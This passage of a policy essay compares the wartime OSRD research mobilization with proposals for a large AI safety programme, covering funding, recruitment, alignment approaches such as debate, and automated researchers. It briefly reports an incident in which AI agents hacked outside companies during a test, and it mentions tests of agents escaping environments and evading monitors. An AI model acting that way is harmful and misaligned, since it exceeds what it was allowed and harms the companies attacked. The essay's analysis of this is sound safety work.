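By late 1941 most of the leading American physicists were working for OSRD, many of them on subjects they had never studied. If large changes of subject usually lead to weaker work, their success with radar needs explaining. Nobody has measured a pivot penalty for OSRD's researchers, so any explanation relies partly on inference.

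Microwave radar had very few experts in 1940, so a newcomer could not be far behind them. The nuclear physicists' experience with cyclotrons also made their move to radar shorter than the change of subject suggests. The shortage of experts is documented, but the conclusion that the penalty for changing subject was therefore small is an inference. Hill and colleagues found that the penalty has grown since 1970, when their data begin, which makes a smaller penalty in 1940 plausible but does not prove it.

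The central laboratories probably also helped scientists change subject. Newcomers to the Radiation Laboratory learned from Bowen and worked beside engineers, which may have made up for their missing expertise. This is an inference, but it has some indirect support from the finding that doctoral applicants did better when they had a sponsor in the new field. Ordinary collaboration does not seem to be enough, because Hill and colleagues found the penalty among researchers with collaborators and among those with funding. But few modern collaborations put hundreds of people in one building to work on the same device.

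A third explanation is that many of the staff worked on radar full time for several years, while a modern scientist who adds a COVID-19 paper to an existing programme gets much less practice in the new subject. The pivot studies do not follow people through a complete and lasting change of subject, so they do not show whether several years of full-time work would remove the penalty.

OSRD also judged researchers by whether their devices worked, so they did not need to persuade the journals of a new field. This is a weaker explanation, since the modern penalty for changing subject also appears in patents and market value, which depend less on academic opinion. Field tests may have helped in another way, because they quickly exposed bad ideas. It may take years for a knowledgeable reader to find a bad idea in a paper far from its author's earlier work.

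The penalty may also have existed without showing up in the record. Baxter and the laboratories' own historians wrote mostly about projects that succeeded. OSRD needed only a few devices to work, and it had enough people and money to absorb many failures. The highly cited papers from OSRD's medical branch are only weak evidence against a large penalty, because its researchers wrote their own proposals and may not have moved far from their earlier subjects.

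## Could a similar mobilization work for AI safety?

People have been calling for a new Manhattan Project for artificial intelligence (AI) since at least 2023. Some want the government to speed up the development of more powerful AI, while others want it to fund AI safety research, which tries to make AI systems behave as intended and to prevent severe harm from them.

### Projects to build stronger AI

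In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire artificial general intelligence (AGI). MeriTalk reports that the commission listed this first among its 32 recommendations and defined AGI as systems at least as good as people at every kind of mental work. Leading AI companies would receive long-term contracts and funding, according to The Decoder's *US Congress pushes for Manhattan Project-style AGI program to outpace China*. The headline overstates Congress's role, since the commission can only make recommendations.

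A year later, President Donald Trump launched a different project with the order *Launching the Genesis Mission* (Federal Register, 2025), which called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project". The Department of Energy leads the Genesis Mission, which uses AI and powerful computers to speed up scientific research. It looks more like OSRD than like the Manhattan Project because it supports many projects at once, with 297 in the first year according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

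About 15 federal agencies have committed more than $5 billion to Genesis, and companies have promised $2.5 billion in computing and access to their models, according to FedScoop's *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. Congress has been less generous than it was to OSRD. Both chambers rejected a White House request for $1.2 billion for the Energy Department's AI and quantum office, and in November 2026 a Senate committee proposed about $468 million for work related to Genesis. *Genesis Mission Chief Takes Stock One Year In* (Zhang 2026) reports that the mission's director, Darío Gil, has also had to deny that his office is diverting other research money to it. Some of the $5 billion may be money the agencies would have spent on science anyway.

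### How rivals might react

A national project to build AGI could provoke the countries it was meant to outpace, according to *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) by Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety; Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google; and Alexandr Wang, then the head of Scale AI. Nolan (2025) reported their warning in *Former Google CEO Eric Schmidt sounds the alarm over a ‘Manhattan Project’*.

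"Superintelligence Strategy" argues that if one country seemed close to building an AI that would give it lasting dominance, its rivals would try to stop it. They might sabotage its training runs with cyberattacks or, as a last resort, bomb its data centres. The paper calls this standoff "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and suggests that the threat of sabotage could restrain every country.

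Nobody has tested the prediction, which assumes that rivals know how close a project is to success when even its own staff might not. Gibbons (2026) argues in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* that nuclear analogies, which include the comparison with deterrence, are misdirecting AI policy. Still, sabotage is a more realistic danger now than it was for the Manhattan Project, whose plants were out of reach of German bombers. A large data centre is hard to hide and depends on computer networks.

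A safety project should seem less threatening than an AGI project, since its results alone would not give any country a lead. But if it worked in secret on the most powerful models, as OSRD did on weapons, other governments would struggle to tell the two apart.

### Proposals and programmes for safety

Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, called for a Manhattan Project for AI safety in Politico in May 2023. He wrote that many experts on global risk consider a powerful, uncontrolled AI the most likely way for humanity to wipe itself out. Days later, Salon (2023) published a similar proposal for a "San Francisco Project", which would gather leading researchers to work out how to build safe AI before anyone built AGI.

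Some later proposals combine safety with competition. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *How Trump can make AI safe* argues for a Manhattan Project that would make AI reliably serve American interests and also keep the country's technological edge. Leaders of such a project would have to choose between these aims when they conflict.

No government has mobilized AI safety research on a wartime scale. The nearest equivalent is the Alignment Project, a fund launched in 2025 by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced AI models. The project funds research on alignment, which means making AI systems act as people intend. In February 2026 the UK government announced the first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries, from a fund of £27 million that included £5.6 million from OpenAI. The institute offers up to £1 million to researchers from any discipline, and the average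 award was about £450,000.

In July 2026 employees of AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. Willison counted 1,324 signatures, including those of Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and Jakub Pachocki, the chief scientist of OpenAI. According to Fortune (2026), the letter states that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asks the US government to support an international effort to develop them. The signers want more than research, but developing such tools would suit a programme like OSRD. One tool might be a way to check that a rival has slowed down, and governments could tell whether it worked.

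### How large is the field?

Stephen McAleese's *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025*, the best-known count of safety researchers, estimated that about 600 people worked full time on technical AI safety and 500 on non-technical work such as policy, up from about 300 and 100 in 2022. McAleese listed organizations and estimated the staff at each, so he probably missed academics and others whose employers do not describe their work as AI safety. The count also predates the growth of 2026.

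Even if AI safety has twice as many technical researchers as estimated, the field is still small. The Radiation Laboratory alone had nearly 4,000 staff at its peak, though many had no technical training.

Nobody seems to have an up-to-date total for funding either. The table lists some of the larger sums, with two other kinds of AI spending for comparison.

| Recipient | Money | What it is for |
|---|---|---|
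| Resolution, a nonprofit founded in 2026 | $160 million, of which $52 million is conditional | Alignment research |
| UK Alignment Project, first round | £27 million | Grants to outside researchers |
| UK AI Security Institute | about £66 million a year | Testing models, and research |
| Its US equivalent | $10 million a year | Testing models, and research |
| 29 new private AI labs | $23 billion over two years | Mostly building new AI systems |
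| Genesis Mission | over $5 billion from agencies | Using AI for science |

These sums cannot be added because some are yearly budgets and others are single awards. Mint's opinion piece *AI oversight* gives the figures for the two government institutes. The Straits Times' *Britain pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* reports that the British institute will get a further £120 million. Pirate Wires (2026) quotes the head of Coefficient Giving, the philanthropic organization that funds Resolution, who called the award its largest yet for technical AI safety. The 29 private labs raised more than 140 times the amount of that award.

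The argument for a wartime-style safety programme depends on four claims: the problem is urgent, able researchers work in nearby fields, money and organization can move them into safety research, and their work would produce usable results in time.

### Is the problem urgent?

In 1940 the danger was plain, because Germany had just conquered France. Part of the case for urgency in AI rests on forecasts, which change too quickly to be a good guide to how much time a research programme has. Hammond supported his proposal with predictions from the website Metaculus, where the expected date of a "weak" form of AGI had moved from about 2040 to 2026 in two years. The Foundation for American Innovation's *A Manhattan Project for AI Safety* (2023) reprints the passage.

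There is now some direct evidence as well. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves, broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. Townhall's *Don't Pace the Frontier. Point It at Cancer* (2026) reports that more than a thousand agents hacked outside companies, but METR, an organization that evaluates AI systems, investigated the attack and found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents took part. The incident makes the problem harder to dismiss as speculation, though it does not show that AI could escape human control altogether.

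The threat from AI is serious enough to justify preparing for it even if the forecasts are wrong by several years. OSRD's founders also prepared for a war the United States had not yet joined.

A bigger difference is that AI safety has no shared enemy. Fear of Germany gave scientists, companies and the armed forces the same goal. Today American officials most often name China as their rival, and that rivalry encourages them to build stronger AI faster. The commission's proposal for an AGI programme came from this concern. A government that borrowed the language of wartime mobilization might therefore end up with a project to speed up AI.

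### Are there able researchers nearby?

A mobilization today could draw on far more firms and universities than one in 1940. Gross and Sampat note that OSRD could call on hundreds of firms and dozens of universities, whereas the United States now has thousands of capable firms and nearly 300 active research universities.

People in several fields outside AI have relevant skills. The organization Resolution wants to use complexity theory (which studies how hard problems are for computers to solve), game theory and the mathematics of how neural networks learn. One of its founders, Daniel Murfet, gave up a tenured post in pure mathematics to work on alignment. Security engineers could help protect AI models from theft without changing subject much.

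The pivot penalty may be smaller in a young field like alignment, as it probably was in radar. But newcomers to radar had Bowen to teach them, while alignment has few experienced researchers. Resolution describes the shortage of researchers who could help found new organizations as one limit on how fast donors can spend money well.

### Can money and organization move them?

Money can now arrive quickly. Coefficient Giving confirmed Resolution's grant six weeks after their first conversation. Resolution expects more donations from the OpenAI Foundation and from people who become rich when Anthropic goes public.

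The grant's first effect, however, was to move people already in the field to a new organization. Resolution's founding team came from the UK AI Security Institute's alignment group, which had run the Alignment Project, and from Timaeus, a small alignment nonprofit. OSRD, by contrast, recruited nuclear physicists who had never worked on radar. A safety programme that mainly hires safety researchers could raise their pay and bring them together without adding many people to the field.

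OSRD also recruited from universities willing to lend their staff. Many of the most suitable people today work for AI companies or new private labs, which can offer shares that may become very valuable. Resolution pays well for a nonprofit but does not try to match those offers. *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* (Singh 2026) reports that the new lab Safe Superintelligence has raised $8 billion. The lab says it will put safety first, but it is also trying to build superintelligence, meaning AI that surpasses people across a broad range of tasks.

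Some researchers will give up money for reasons of conscience. In *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, thezvi quotes Robert O'Callahan, who resigned from a Google team designing faster AI chips because he thought AI was already advancing too fast. The signatures on *Pacing the Frontier* suggest that many more people at AI companies are worried. But signing a letter is a much smaller sacrifice than leaving a job, and AI researchers face no imminent draft into the Army.

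Researchers who do leave may lose access to the advanced models they need to study. Alignment researchers need these models somewhat as radar engineers needed the magnetron. Resolution expects companies to withhold their newest models from outside groups that lack strong security, sometimes because they will have no choice. The US government has already restricted some models.

A company can move its own staff more easily. In August 2026 Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy. That equals a quarter of McAleese's count of the technical safety field, and the company needed no outside money. The engineers probably did not have to change subject much, since building dependable software is close to their previous work. But most of the new work would not count as alignment research, and the company can send them back to products whenever it likes. The move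 is good evidence that an employer can quickly shift people to neighbouring work. We can learn little from it about whether mathematicians or physicists would move to alignment.

Competition limits how far a company will go to make AI safe. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes a growing belief among AI leaders that development may need to slow but that any lab slowing alone would fall behind. Safety research is easier to agree on than a slowdown, because a lab can do more of it while it keeps building. It still takes engineers and computers away from products, so competition discourages it too.

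### Would the results arrive in time?

OSRD's successes usually built on science that already worked, and alignment has less of that to build on. Resolution's founders write that they know of no approach that is highly likely to succeed by itself, and that the work of understanding why neural networks behave as they do is unfinished.

Developers can test how a model behaves in settings they control, but they want to know how it will behave on long tasks in the outside world. Resolution hopes to find principled reasons to trust the model there. One such reason would be an asymptotic guarantee, a proof that the chance of unsafe behaviour falls to a tolerable level if training is long enough and uses enough data. Such guarantees exist for some simple learning algorithms but not for the neural networks in use today. Resolution will try to prove them under simplifying assumptions and then bring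 real training as close to those assumptions as it can.

The group therefore plans to pursue several approaches at once, as OSRD did with uranium. In one approach, debate, two AI systems argue a question and a judge who knows less than either decides between them. Mathematicians might show that honest arguments win when both sides play perfectly, but that result would be useless if ordinary training never produced such players. A theory of how networks learn could help find out whether it does. Partial success in both the mathematics and the learning theory might be enough, although neither would work alone. This is a good reason to put the approaches in one organization. It did not apply to OSRD's routes to uranium-235, because each could produce the material by itself.

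Resolution also expects all its approaches to rely heavily on AI systems that do research. If those systems are unreliable, several approaches could fail together.

The lack of a clear test is the hardest difference to overcome. The Navy could fire proximity fuzes over water, count how many worked and tolerate many failures. Nobody has an equivalent test for a superintelligent system. Singh writes that testing can reveal failures but cannot prove that none remain, and a single failure might matter more than thousands of successes. AI companies would also build the systems and be the main users of the results, so they would have an interest in concluding that a model is safe enough.

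The armed services were an imperfect customer for OSRD's work. Gross and Sampat call the military large, bureaucratic and diffuse, but its officers agreed that anti-aircraft shells needed to hit planes. AI safety researchers, by contrast, disagree about which dangers matter most and what evidence would settle the question.

Some safety work has clear tests. Engineers can measure whether an attacker can steal a model, whether agents can break out of a test environment, and whether a monitor detects such attempts. The OSRD model fits these problems much better than it fits the search for a general theory of alignment. The wartime record suggests awarding the first large contracts for the testable work and giving smaller grants to many theorists.

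### Does a small field gain most from extra money?

Supporters of a larger effort can point to diminishing returns. If useful results grow with the square root of the number of researchers, four times as many researchers produce twice as much. Going from 600 researchers to 1,200 would then raise output by 41 percent, while adding 600 to a field of 6,000 would raise it by only 5 percent. In absolute terms, the smaller field would gain about 2.7 times as much.

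The true relationship is unknown and may be more favourable at first. Resolution argues that researchers with complementary skills need to work together every day. If separate groups exchange ideas only every six months and superintelligence arrives in three years, they will have six chances to learn from one another. OSRD's Chemistry Division set up central groups for similar reasons, after trying to avoid them.

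The argument fails if there are too few good problems or too few people able to recognize them. Resolution plans to have 40 to 80 staff within two years, so its grant comes to $2–4 million per person. The figure is high partly because Resolution wants to buy a lot of computing, but it also suggests that money is no longer the tightest limit. Resolution does not plan to hire people who need much mentoring, and it concedes that recruiting experienced researchers may leave fewer opportunities for beginners. Donors could make things worse if they all competed for the same few people. Paying those people to train newcomers would help more, although it would slow their own research at first.

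Funding for safety research might also speed up AI development. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, helped develop reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people's judgments of a model's answers guide its training. This method is now the main technique for alignment, but it also helped turn language models into popular products. Useful safety research will often have this effect, because customers want AI that does what they ask. The benefit to safety could still outweigh the risk from faster progress, and companies would probably have found some of these techniques anyway. A funder can reduce the risk by favouring work with less commercial value, such as tests for dangerous behaviour or security against theft.

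The two sides disagree partly because they have different projects in mind. A few hundred more security engineers with defined tasks would probably have enough useful work, but a sudden tenfold increase in grants for alignment theory would probably bring in more proposals than qualified people could judge.

### Automated researchers

AI systems that do research could make the shortage of people matter less. Resolution gives two reasons to think this is becoming possible. AI agents that write software have improved rapidly since late 2025, so they can run experiments, and AI models have begun to produce new mathematics. One model disproved a conjecture by Paul Erdős about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart.

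Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues reported in August 2026 that automated researchers had mitigated ten out of ten target failures. That is impressive, but ten cases are too few to establish that the method nearly always works. A method with a true success rate of 74 percent would succeed ten times in a row about 5 percent of the time. Mitigating a failure can also mean only making it less common. Somebody had already identified these failures, and finding ones that nobody has thought of may be harder.

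Resolution's founders are themselves not confident that automation will work in time, even if the AI systems are not trying to deceive anyone. They think that AI systems lack the best human researchers' judgment about which theorems to prove and which experiments to run, and that some mistakes will be very hard to catch. They propose to address these problems by checking results against both theory and experiment.

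An example shows why the second check matters. Suppose that one in ten automated results is real progress, and that a check passes 90 percent of the real results and 20 percent of the false ones. Of every 100 results, 9 real and 18 false ones pass, so only a third of those are real. A second, independent check with the same pass rates leaves about 8 real and 4 false ones, which raises the share to 69 percent. If both checks miss the same mistakes, the second adds much less.

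If automated research works well, computing power could replace people as the scarce input. The War Production Board, which controlled scarce materials, would then be a better model than OSRD, whose main achievement was moving researchers into war work. A modern equivalent of the Board would reserve computing power for safety research.

AI companies own much of the computing and decide how to use it. Townhall cites an estimate that the leading developers spend less than 40 percent of their computing on running models for users, and it proposes that each commit at least 75 percent to that use to slow the development of AI that improves itself. But capping all other uses at 25 percent would also limit safety research, unless the rule exempted it. Reserving a share for safety would address the problem more directly, though companies might relabel ordinary research to fill it.

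Automation would not necessarily favour safety, because the same agents can work on making AI more capable, and the companies have more money for that. A programme that relied on agents would also need people to check their results, so the shortage of experienced researchers would shrink but not disappear.

### What could a safety programme copy from OSRD?

The easiest practice to copy is the survey that Conant and Jewett carried out in the summer of 1940. A government or foundation could ask universities and companies which of their people have relevant skills, what they are working on and whether they would switch to AI safety. This would cost little and give a better estimate of potential recruits than a count of people already working on it.

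An AI safety mobilization could also copy OSRD's fast approval and short contracts. Philanthropic funders already move quickly. Government agencies find this harder, and Gross and Sampat suggest special contract procedures for emergencies or a standby agency.

A central laboratory for AI safety could train newcomers as the Radiation Laboratory did, which Resolution has chosen not to do. It could put physicists, mathematicians and security engineers beside the few people with experience, and pay them to work on AI safety full time for several years. It would need secure access to advanced models, and would probably have to negotiate for it as hard as the NDRC negotiated over patents.

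AI safety also has a rough counterpart to OSRD's military liaison officers. Townhall reports that companies agreed, in a voluntary September 2026 accord with the White House, to let outside evaluators work inside their labs. If the evaluators get real access, they could tell researchers elsewhere which problems the companies face and whether a proposed remedy works on current models.

Such an office could also help by collecting and comparing results. In an article on the LSE's website, Gross and Sampat write that COVID-19 research suffered because too many people worked on the same questions and nobody sorted good evidence from bad. They recommend "air traffic control" across research programmes. AI safety is a small field now, but it would face the same problems if it grew quickly, especially if automated researchers produced thousands of papers. Gross and Sampat also warn that close coordination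 can do harm when managers have too little time for it, which is a reason for the office to share information and leave most choices to the researchers.

Bush's political position would be much harder to reproduce, because he reported to a president who wanted his agency to succeed. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, expects Congress to be more willing to act after the November 2026 elections, and reports that four in five Americans want safety rules even if they slow AI down. But Trump opposes binding regulation and a deliberate slowdown, and he can veto bills. Paying for research is less controversial than regulating companies, so he might accept a safety programme that he could present as a way to keep American AI secure. Such a programme would be close to the combined project proposed in the Las Vegas Review-Journal, and its director would need enough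 independence to publish results that the companies and the White House did not like.
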